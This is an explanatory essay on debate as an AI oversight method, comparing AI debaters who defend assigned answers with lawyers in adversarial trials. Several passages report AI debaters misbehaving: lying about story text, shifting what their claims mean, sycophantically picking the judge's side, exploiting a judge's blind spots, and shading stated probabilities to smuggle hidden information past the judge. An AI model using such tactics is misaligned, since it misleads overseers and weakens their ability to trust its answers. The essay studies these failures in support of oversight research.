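# How firmly AI debaters should hold assigned positions in debate-based oversight

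## What does it mean for an AI debater to hold an assigned position?

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them (a person or a weaker AI model) decides which answer is right. Developers can use the verdict to check an answer or to train the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. In many later experiments, the experimenters decide which answer each debater defends, a rule that was not in the original proposal. The answer a debater is given to defend is its assigned position. The rule does not specify what a debater should do when the judge doubts that position or the opponent attacks it.

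Debate is meant to address a problem with how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward whatever they rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a case where they could not, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent must choose among several plausible options at many points and follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) say that when raters cannot tell true from false, training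 teaches models to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. Researchers call the search for better methods scalable oversight. Debate is one such method, and its premise is that a second AI, equally able and motivated to find the flaw, will point it out to the judge.

### How a judged debate runs

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
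3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: what one debater gains, the other loses.

Later versions vary the debate format and the reward. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the two debaters wrote their arguments for each round simultaneously, and in one variant the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge cast eight votes on each debate, and each debater's reward was its share of them. If six votes went to the model that had proposed a solution, it received 0.75 and its critic received 0.25.

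To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with a consultant who defends the wrong answer exactly half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that it also resembles ordinary chatbot use, in which one model argues for its answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

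In the 2018 proposal, the debaters pick their own answers and may even pick the same one. Experimenters assign answers mainly for measurement. If one debater must defend the right answer and the other a wrong one, the experimenter knows which answer the judge should choose and can count how often the judge chooses it. Assigning a consultant the right answer half the time also stops the judge from inferring anything from which answer the consultant defends. Khan and colleagues swapped the sides and averaged the results, because some answers are easier to defend than others.

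In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required each debater to keep to one coherent line of reasoning. They worried that newer models tuned to be truthful might otherwise express the same content in different words.

Debate and consultancy protocols do not have to assign positions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that a consultant who must defend an answer it would not endorse can be an artificially weak baseline, in which case beating it proves less than it seems to. In their own protocol, the critic is allowed to agree with the answer it reviews. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests assigned positions alongside versions called open consultancy and open debate, in which the consultant,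 or one of the debaters, chooses its answer.

### A spy, two Cubans and an invoice

Michael and colleagues built their debates around science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as verbatim. In one of the stories, *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov is on a mission in Stockholm and sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The debate question is why. Answer A is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

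Answer A is right. Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table and later drops it in a stolen car outside the hospital where his team is attempting a kidnapping. The Cubans are arrested and complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them. But a good quotation supports answer B. Before the sale, Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." A judge who has not read the story could choose either answer, and the judge of the human debate began at 50 percent for each.

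Debater B, then, has the wrong answer, and probably knows this from reading the story, though it may not. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) stress that lying requires believing that the claim is false. A debater that believed a wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the truth.

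### Commitment, persistence and candor

Someone who calls Debater B firm might mean any of three things.

Commitment means that a debater cannot change or reinterpret a claim after stating it. For example, a debater that has claimed "he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans" cannot later weaken this to "he wanted trouble of some sort". Without commitment, the opponent has no fixed claim to refute. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* reports that in early free-text debates at OpenAI, the dishonest debater could often avoid being held to a definite claim.

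Persistence means continuing to argue for a position after the judge or the opponent has pushed back. Michael and colleagues scored each of their human debaters by the base-2 logarithm of the final probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. Raising that probability from 1 percent to 10 percent is worth about 3.3 points, the same as raising it from 10 percent to 100 percent, so a debater who is losing badly can still gain a lot by continuing to argue. The researchers also deducted points from the judge for every extra round, but not from the debaters, because they did not want to give a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose faster.

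Candor means not stating falsehoods to the judge, correcting one's own errors, and disclosing what the rules require. Debater B doesn't have to announce that its answer is wrong, because the judge knows that the protocol assigned the sides and has no reason to take "the answer is B" as a statement of what Debater B believes. But candor does forbid it from denying that the Cubans end up under arrest. Whether it must mention the arrest unprompted depends on the rules, which can be sparse. Michael and colleagues, for example, never specified which strategies their human debaters could use.

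A debater concedes by admitting that the other side has won a point or the whole question. When Michael and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a debater, their instructions allowed it to give up particular sub-claims but told it to "never cede your initial answer".

A debater can have any one of commitment, persistence and candor without the other two. The human Debater B on *The Cool War* showed commitment by keeping their answer to the end, but not much persistence, because they spent their last turn supplying a passage the judge had asked for and left the evidence about the arrest unanswered. If they had also told the judge that the Cubans got home safely, they would have shown commitment without candor or much persistence.

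GPT-4, defending the same answer, did nearly the opposite. It kept arguing round after round, but it stretched its claim, and its candor is doubtful. It maintained that the text had no explicit evidence that the Cubans were merely scapegoats, which is hard to reconcile with their complaint about the Russian. Later it used the frame-up to support its own answer, arguing that the arrests added to the potential for disturbances near American territory, even though the arrests took place in Stockholm.

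A Debater B that was candid and nothing more would read out the line about the invoice, say that Pashkov may have wanted something else after all, and stop.

Persistence and candor conflict when the assigned answer is wrong. OpenAI's web page *AI safety via debate* (2018), which presented the original proposal, describes a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The honest player points to the cat's green eye. The other player cannot admit that it is an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass and then has to reconcile that claim with the surrounding pixels.

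### Pressure from the judge and from the opponent

A judge puts pressure on debaters by stating a belief, voicing a doubt or asking a question. In the hidden-story debates, the judge reported a probability for each answer every round, and the debaters could see these probabilities. They are good evidence of what the judge has understood so far, but not about the story itself, which the judge has not read.

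This kind of pressure can arise before the debate begins. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues told each model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own view, then asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to pick the judge's side, a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with someone because of what they think rather than because of the evidence. In the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' prior beliefs and didn't show them to the debaters.

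An opponent can press a debater by rebutting, which offers a reason or a piece of evidence, or by insisting, which only repeats the claim. Debater B can check a rebuttal against the story but has nothing to check when the opponent just insists. Because the game is zero-sum, the opponent benefits if B concedes, whether or not the concession is warranted. The judge in these experiments is sincere but uninformed, while the opponent is informed but has an interest in the outcome, so a debater has reason to discount what they say differently. The judge does have authority over some things. Michael and colleagues note that when a real user asks a debate system an ambiguous question, the question's meaning depends on that user's situation and purposes.

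### The four cases

Pressure on a debater is well founded when the objection behind it is true and relevant to the question. This does not depend on whether the debater's side is right, since people raise bad objections to wrong answers and good objections to poor arguments for right ones. The transcripts that Michael and colleagues published include all four combinations of well-founded or unfounded pressure with a right or wrong side.

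In the debate on *The Cool War*, Debater A was assigned the right answer and faced an unfounded objection from the judge. After the first round, the judge moved to 70 percent for answer B, saying that Debater A's evidence had not mentioned arms. Debater A pointed out, not very politely, that it had, and the judge apologised and moved to 60 percent for answer A.

Pressure can also be well founded when the debater is on the right side. The same judge then asked how buying arms had led to the arrest and in what sense anyone had framed the Cubans, which Debater A had not shown. Debater A quoted the line about the invoice in the stolen car, and the judge's confidence in the right answer reached 99 percent. Debater A needed better evidence, but sometimes a debater needs to retract a claim instead. In another debate, the debater with the right answer lied about the story, the opponent exposed the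 lie, and the right answer lost.

A consultant on the story *Muck Man* had to argue, wrongly, that the main benefit of becoming a "changeling" (a person physically altered for life on another planet) was superhuman powers. The right answer was efficient labor and shorter prison sentences. The judge rightly kept demanding the missing passages, which eventually showed that hardly anyone wanted the change and that a law let convicts earn their freedom by undergoing it. The consultant conceded that labor and shorter sentences were benefits but kept arguing that they were secondary. The judge ended up assigning 90 percent probability to the right answer and complained about how the consultant had handled quotations.

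In a consultancy on *The Cool War*, a human consultant defended answer B, which was wrong, with no opponent. Late in the session, the judge wanted proof that the man selling the arms was the real Pashkov and not an American colonel surgically altered to look like him. The doubt was unfounded, and the consultant answered it. Answering a bad objection truthfully is fair, but here it helped a wrong answer, and the judge finished 60 percent confident in B.

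A debater that gives way too easily deprives the judge of a case. If Debater A had given way when the judge was 70 percent against it, the judge would never have heard about the invoice. But a debater that never gives way may mislead the judge. The consultant who held to answer B for eleven turns left the judge with the wrong answer and, when asked what the other side might argue, mentioned the arrests but left out the planted invoice.

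In real use, nobody knows in advance which debater is right, so both must work under the same instruction. They could both be told to stand firm when they are right and concede when they are wrong, but a system that reliably did so would hardly need a judge. An audience member at a talk by Julian Michael asked whether rewarding good debaters also rewards manipulation. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, called this a common worry and replied that the other debater has to expose manipulation, with help from rules of engagement that the judge enforces, which makes the answer depend heavily on those rules.

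Lawyers' ethics is relevant here because lawyers also argue for a side that somebody else chose, before a judge or jury who must rely on what the parties present. Their profession has had to work out when pressing a weak case is legitimate and when it deceives the court. The main difference is that an AI debater has no client to protect, so it lacks one of the reasons a lawyer may have for withholding information. Attorney–client privilege protects the lawyer's relationship with the client, and the forum post *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* treats it as an exception to evidence law's general aim of finding the truth.

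## Why does the theory of debate bind each debater to one claim?

Irving and colleagues designed debate for a judge who cannot check a whole answer but may be able to check a small piece of it. The two debaters narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can settle alone, and whoever is right about that point wins the debate. The design depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Experiments are needed to show whether this holds for real judges, but even in theory it fails if a debater can change its claim after the other side has answered it.

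### Alaska, Bali and Hawaii

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the question of where to go on vacation as its first example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them believes that no further statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's confidence does not end the debate, because the judge may at first have felt sure of Bali only because they had forgotten about the passport, and then sure of Alaska only because they had never heard of expedited service.

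If Alice had changed her answer to Hawaii instead of bringing up the passport, she would have lost under the rules, even if Hawaii were the best destination, because Bob's Bali had already defeated her first answer. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be odd in a human discussion, where people are supposed to learn from each other, but they are interested in how agents play after training, when each uses its best arguments. Because an agent loses whenever it switches, it has a reason to open with the answer it can defend to the end.

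Binding each debater to one claim keeps debates short. All the considerations that bear on the vacation, such as beaches, temperatures and the time of year, form a tree with their replies and the replies to those. The tree is far too large to show anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. If two strong opponents chose the path, it is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between professionals gives an amateur evidence of which player is probably better. The game would be much weaker evidence if the players could take back any move that turned out badly.

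### Counting primes by halves

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some enormous limit. The judge can test whether one number is prime, but can't test them all. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together fix the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

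When the limit is 16, there are six primes to count (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice says there are seven, with four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Only the second count is wrong, so Bob picks the upper half. Alice puts one prime in 9 to 12 and two in 13 to 16, and Bob picks 13 to 16. She puts one in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16, and Bob picks 15 to 16. She says the prime is 15. The judge divides 15 by 3 and finds that it isn't prime, so Alice loses. Four halvings are enough for 16 numbers, and a hundred would be enough for about 10^30.

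If Alice can revise her claims, she can win with an incorrect total of seven. After Bob picks the upper half, she says that she misspoke and that there are five primes up to 8 and two above it. The two is correct, so Bob can't find an error in the upper half. The error is now in the lower half, which he can no longer check.

Bob must also be bound to one claim. If he could attack the upper half of the range, fail, and then attack the lower half, an honest Alice would have to defend every number in the range, and the debate would take as long as the count it was meant to replace. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. A debater who says that a certain lemma contains the first mistake cannot then reject an earlier step, because calling it the first mistake means accepting everything before it.

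### What the PSPACE result says

To turn the idea into a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer only fairly easy questions. With evidence from one debater, it can also confirm any answer that has a short, checkable proof, which covers the larger class of questions called NP. With two debaters, the answer to a question q is yes when Alice can make a statement x such that H accepts no matter what reply y Bob gives, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

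Each further turn adds another symbol to the front of the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with polynomial memory and unlimited time. This class includes counting primes and working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never make a mistake, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. It shows that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit the method.

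The order of the symbols matters, because ∃x ∀y means that Alice chooses first and cannot change her choice. If she could change x after hearing y, the formula would become ∀y ∃x, which is easier to satisfy. For example, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. A debater who may amend its claims can seem to prove that there is a largest whole number by naming one and, whenever the opponent names a larger one, saying that it meant one larger still.

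### What commitment was worth in an experiment

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment that measured the effect of commitment. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection from only a few of each image's nonzero pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four. In the debates, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels. One argued for the true digit, and the other wanted the judge to get it wrong. Neither could lie about a pixel.

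In one condition, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge then compared only the two named digits. In the other, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to shift | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

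With four pixels, debate alone added 11.5 percentage points to the judge's accuracy, and the advance declaration added another 25.5. When the honest player moved first and the liar was free to change its claim, the judge was right 51.0 percent of the time, hardly better than with random pixels.

Precommitment kept the liar from changing its lie in response to the pixels already revealed. It also let the honest player look for the pixel that separates a 4 from a 9 without worrying about the other eight digits. Having two digits to choose from instead of ten does not by itself explain why the judge did better, because the liar could try all nine false digits in separate games and counted as the winner if any of them worked. Irving and colleagues describe precommitment as crucial, and the results support this for their game. However, the players were search programs that could try out thousands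 of continuations on the judge before each move, and "this is a 9" has a more definite meaning than most sentences in an argument.

### Claims in ordinary language

In late 2019 Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles. The team made debaters break their arguments into short claims and then focus on one of them. *Writeup* describes how the dishonest debaters responded by using vague words and shifting what they meant.

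One puzzle involved an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that any water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but its displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made that step true. The honest debater could not reliably explain the trick in 250 characters to a judge who didn't know the physics.

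The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which step the debater would attack. Asked whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air, the copy cannot tell which answer will help it later. If copies answer consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever step their answer makes false. If they answer differently, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long even to check. There is less practical evidence. *Writeup* describes cross-examination as promising in several examples, but nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had to devise substitutes. In one that has not yet been tested, a teammate waits outside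 the room and answers from the earlier transcript.

The same rules allowed debaters to concede points. A debater could concede an objection, which then became part of its own argument, or challenge it, in which case the objection might decide the whole debate. So a debater could give up a detail while keeping its answer, and took a large risk by defending a false detail. The team noticed that the incentives were not quite right, because a debater with a 10 percent chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better than 10 percent chance of succeeding, however poor the objection is.

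### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes once played both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was confident that, ignoring friction, it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

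Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a cleaner example. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its divisors, which can be so hard to find that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, sorts the possible divisors into, say, ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Both debaters know that at least one claim is false, but neither can find which range contains a divisor. The honest debater has to pick a range, then a smaller range within it, and will almost certainly end up in one with no divisor. Holding the dishonest debater to its claims doesn't help, because it can win without changing any of them.

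One solution is to make one debater write out a computation step by step, while the other either accepts it or points to a bad step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols of this kind. In them, the honest side can win with work polynomial in the size of the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is.

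Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated that a judge has to read at most about log₂(s) + 3 bits of the transcript for a computation carried out by a circuit of s logic gates. With a million gates, that is about 23 bits. Twenty identify the gate the challenger objects to, one gives the output the first debater claimed for it, and two give its inputs. The first debater puts every claim on record before the challenger chooses a gate, and the challenger chooses only once.

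Writing everything out takes a lot of work, though. A debater defending a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, whereas an ordinary debate would examine only the disputed part.

### Stating a probability instead of a yes or no

An honest debater loses to an obfuscated argument because it has to say where the flaw is when it knows only that one exists. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already proposed two ways to soften all-or-nothing positions. They wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, provided it could also show that the ignorance was justified. Without that condition, a debater could plead ignorance about everything. For arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could attack a weak one only if the debater had overstated it.

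Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper on obfuscation, makes probabilities the whole job of one side. It works roughly as follows.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely the answer "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks that subclaim down further, and Bob estimates again.
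5. Each estimate is scored against the ones that Bob gives a level further down, and the last against a human judgment. Alice gains in proportion to his error if she called its direction correctly, and Bob loses the same amount.

Both debaters know the number is not prime. If exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false, Bob can say that he is sure one of them is false and that each has a one in ten chance of being the false one. Alice will probably pick a range that contains no divisor and say, correctly, that Bob gave that claim too low a probability. But he was off by only 0.1, and if she does the same a level down, he will be off by about 0.01. She gains very little, and Bob never has to find the divisor.

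Bob is still committed, since he cannot change his numbers after Alice has chosen where to attack. But his commitment is to a degree of belief, and he gains nothing by sounding surer than he is.

The guarantee for an honest Alice requires what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stability, which means that if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability of ρ times ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be flawed to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that depends delicately on many uncertain steps has a much larger ρ, and Bob can defeat it by doubting each step a little, even if it is correct. But an honest Bob beats false arguments on average whether or not they are stable. The protocol therefore sometimes rejects a true answer to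 avoid accepting false ones.

Its rewards may also provide only a weak training signal. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ at 4 and a depth of three, that minimum is 1/256. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an error in the definition of stability in the theorem's first version.

Li and colleagues have since strengthened the result. In their protocol, honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This holds on every question, whereas earlier guarantees held only on average. They also prove that any protocol that can only ask for human judgments, without examining how those judgments are made, needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed subclaim, so better rules alone will not reduce that number.

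### When the truth still loses

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simplified debate in which nobody can lie. The world is a list of features, each argument reveals one of them, and the judge reasons perfectly but hears only N arguments from each side. The judge reaches the right answer if it depends on at most N features, because an honest debater can reveal them all, but if it depends on N + 1, the debate can end as far from the truth as possible.

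They construct three kinds of question on which this happens. Sometimes one side has more to prove. To show that every part of a machine works, for example, a debater has to go through all the parts, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. Sometimes each new fact reverses the judge's view, so whoever speaks last wins. And sometimes a debater can defeat the truth through persistence, by repeatedly raising alarming points that each take several turns to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

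Kovařík and Carey expect commitments to broad claims to be critical in real debates, because a false account is harder to keep consistent than a true one. Their mathematics does not include these commitments.

Real judges also make mistakes, and the theory can cope with random errors more easily than systematic ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that random errors should average out over the course of training. Systematic errors will not, so the sketch needs them to stay below some bound, but how low that bound must be is an open question. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer an argument toward the judge's blind spots. If the judge is reliably wrong about the small point on which the debate ends, a debater can use that error to win, which is called judge hacking, no matter how firmly the debaters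 were held to their claims earlier in the debate.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large such errors can be. The researchers had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side had been rewritten to exploit a bias, for instance with jargon, padding or fallacies. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. But the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to expose the manipulation, which is its role in the theory.

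Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can make matters worse when the jurors share a bias. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models from 58 to 64 percent, while panels of seven copies of one model went from 51 to 48 percent, a drop too small to be statistically reliable. A 2025 forum post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for protocols that still work when the judge is wrong on a small fraction of questions and nobody knows which. It proposes letting the debater attacking a claim tamper with some of the judge's answers, so that only robust claims survive.

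Even when the verdict is correct, a debater may not be fully candid. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that there are usually many honest ways to win a debate, and a debater can choose among them for reasons of its own. They examine a protocol in which a debater states a probability at every step and the judge overrules it only if the number is off by more than a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, the debater can shade each number up or down to pass on information unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while reducing the debater's chance of winning little or not at all. Commitment doesn't solve this problem, because every number is on record and close enough to the truth.

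### When a refuted debater may stop

None of these protocols requires a debater to keep arguing after the other side has refuted its claim. Once the judge has divided 15 by 3, Alice has nothing left to say. Irving and colleagues also sketch a version with a new agent for every turn, so that the seventh agent on Alice's side has no reason to defend a lie or mistake by the second. They think this version might work better than the two-player game if people can learn to judge single statements from the middle of a debate.

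The theory needs debaters to keep arguing when the judge merely leans the other way. If Alice had resigned when Bali looked like the obvious choice, nobody would have mentioned the passport.

An agent in the 2018 game resigns when it thinks it can't change the judge's mind, which is different from having been refuted. With a perfect judge, the two would coincide. If the judge has blind spots, a debater whose claim has been refuted may still have a fair chance of winning, and an honest debater may be unable to persuade the judge.

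The payoffs also give debaters no reason to resign, because in a zero-sum game a losing debater loses nothing by making one more statement. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight because only winning counts. In a debate, the gamble might be a subtle argument that turns out to be right, or a lie. They suggest that the judge award graded scores instead of a win or a loss, which would give debaters a reason to avoid long shots that make the expected result worse. Kovařík and Carey would end some debates without waiting for a debater to resign. If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence and each side presents its strongest first, the debate can end as soon as nothing the losing side has left could change the outcome.

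## Why do courts rely on partisan advocates?

In the adversary system, used in common-law countries such as the United States and England, each party has a lawyer who argues its side, and a judge or jury with no prior knowledge of the facts decides between them. The lawyers keep arguing even when the judge looks doubtful. In the inquisitorial system of continental Europe, public officials independent of both parties investigate the dispute, and the parties' lawyers have a smaller role. Defenders of the adversary system argue that it finds the truth and protects the rights of the people in court. Only the argument about truth can apply to AI debaters, and it supports some kinds of firmness much better than others.

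### Keeping the judge undecided

The best-known argument that partisan advocates help courts find the truth comes from a 1958 report that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall wrote for a joint conference of American lawyers and law schools. Fuller and Randall argued that someone who hears evidence piece by piece soon recognizes a familiar pattern and labels the case. That person then pays less attention to evidence that doesn't fit the label, so a first guess becomes a conclusion. To avoid this, a judge working alone would have to build the best case for one party, drop it, and then build the best case for the other with equal sympathy. Fuller and Randall doubted that one person can do this. Two committed advocates keep both readings of the case open until the judge has examined each.

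*The Adversary System and the Ethics of Advocacy* (Barrett, 1962) treats the same idea as a pragmatic assumption that a court is somewhat more likely to learn the truth if both parties try as hard as they can to win. Barrett quotes the historian Macaulay, who thought we get the fairest decision "when two men argue as unfairly as possible on opposite sides", because then nothing important escapes notice. Barrett also compares this to the Catholic Church's practice of appointing a "devil's advocate" to present every possible argument against a proposed saint, however slight. The devil's advocate has no client, so he resembles an AI debater more closely than a trial lawyer does.

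This argument supports persisting against a judge's early leaning. If the debater with the right answer on *The Cool War* had given up when the judge first leaned the other way, it would have stopped just when Fuller and Randall thought an advocate most useful. Their argument is weaker once the judge has understood both cases, and it doesn't support hiding evidence, because a judge cannot keep an open mind about facts that nobody mentions. Fuller and Randall also held that an advocate who distorts or obscures the dispute to win is doing the job badly, a limit that Macaulay's version leaves out.

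The argument is also a claim about human psychology, and researchers began testing it in the laboratory in the 1970s. The argument may matter less for an AI judge that reads a finished transcript and votes once, since it doesn't have to commit to a view halfway through.

### The trial as a fight

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, called this way of thinking the "fight" theory in *Courts on Trial* (1949) and contrasted it with a "truth" theory. He accepted that partisan lawyers find evidence a neutral official might miss, but objected to how they treat the evidence afterwards. They coach their own witnesses, fluster honest but timid witnesses on the other side, and spring surprises. Frank compared this to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation.

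Marvin Frankel had been a federal trial judge in New York for nine years when he took up Frank's complaint in a lecture. Frankel (1975) points out in *The Search for Truth* that when two parties flatly contradict each other about whether a driver passed a red light, one of them must be wrong. So for a considerable share of the lawyers in court on any given day, winning is incompatible with the truth. He writes that the process reaches the truth "only as a convenience, a byproduct, or an accidental approximation", and that people who look for facts in history, geography or medicine do not copy the courts. In AI debates with assigned positions and one right answer, winning is incompatible with the truth for exactly half of the debaters.

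Frankel also explains why the judge can't repair the damage by stepping in. The judge sees the case "from a peak of Olympian ignorance", having read no file and investigated nothing. A judge who asks questions may expose one side's secrets and never learn of the other's, or may chase a lead that the lawyers have already studied and abandoned. Frankel interrupted often early in his career and less often later, while his colleague Charles Wyzanski came to interrupt more. In one case Wyzanski told the jury he thought the wrong people had been indicted. That jury could not agree, and a jury under a different judge later convicted the defendants.

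If Frankel is right, a judge's doubts usually show what the judge hasn't heard yet. An advocate who knows the file should therefore answer them with evidence before considering whether to concede. By the same reasoning, the advocate must answer honestly, because the judge has no other source of information.

Frankel wanted to keep the adversary system but change its lawyers' duties. He drafted a rule that would make them report relevant evidence they did not intend to use, and he admitted that it might be "visionary or outrageous, or both". He worried that clients would not pay for a lawyer whose loyalty was divided between the client and the truth, and that a lawyer who had to judge the honesty of a case while arguing it would fight for it less energetically. He also asked whether an ignorant judge is always better than one with an investigator's file. He noted that Americans associate inquisitorial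 justice with torture and secrecy, while most European procedures mix inquisitorial and adversarial methods.

Alschuler's *Lawyers and Truth-Telling* distinguishes two groups of critics who want more truth from trials. Some, like the legal historian John Langbein, would have judges do more of the investigating, while others, like Frankel, would make lawyers more truthful. Alschuler finds Langbein's approach more promising because the market for legal services and lawyers' sense of duty discourage them from revealing what harms their clients. He recalls a public defender who told a class that he had often known his client was lying but had never "known that he knew" it, and so had never broken the rule against presenting false testimony. A developer who tells an AI debater to be candid but rewards it only for winning should expect the reward to discourage candor in a similar way.

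Barrett replies to the critics that a trial has a deadline. A court has to decide once, with the evidence it has, much of it from the memory of fallible witnesses, while a scientist can leave a question open for a successor to settle. He also argues that the presumption of innocence and the right to silence would serve little purpose in a purely scientific inquiry, and he doubts that the public would give them up for greater accuracy.

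The dispute rests on very little measurement. Walpin (2003) defends the American system as logically superior and, in his experience, most often successful. Frankel says he has neither quantified nor tightly documented his own general statements. Real trials, unlike debate experiments, have no answer key for counting errors.

### Protecting the person on trial

The second defense of partisan lawyers would stand even if they made verdicts less accurate. Freedman, in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, describes the American system as a set of basic rights that protect "the dignity of the individual in a free society", as well as a way to resolve disputes. On this view, a person accused by the state deserves someone entirely on his side, whether or not he did it. Even Frankel accepts part of this. He thinks American courts acquit far more guilty people than they convict innocent ones,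 and that this is a drawback of keeping wrongful convictions rare.

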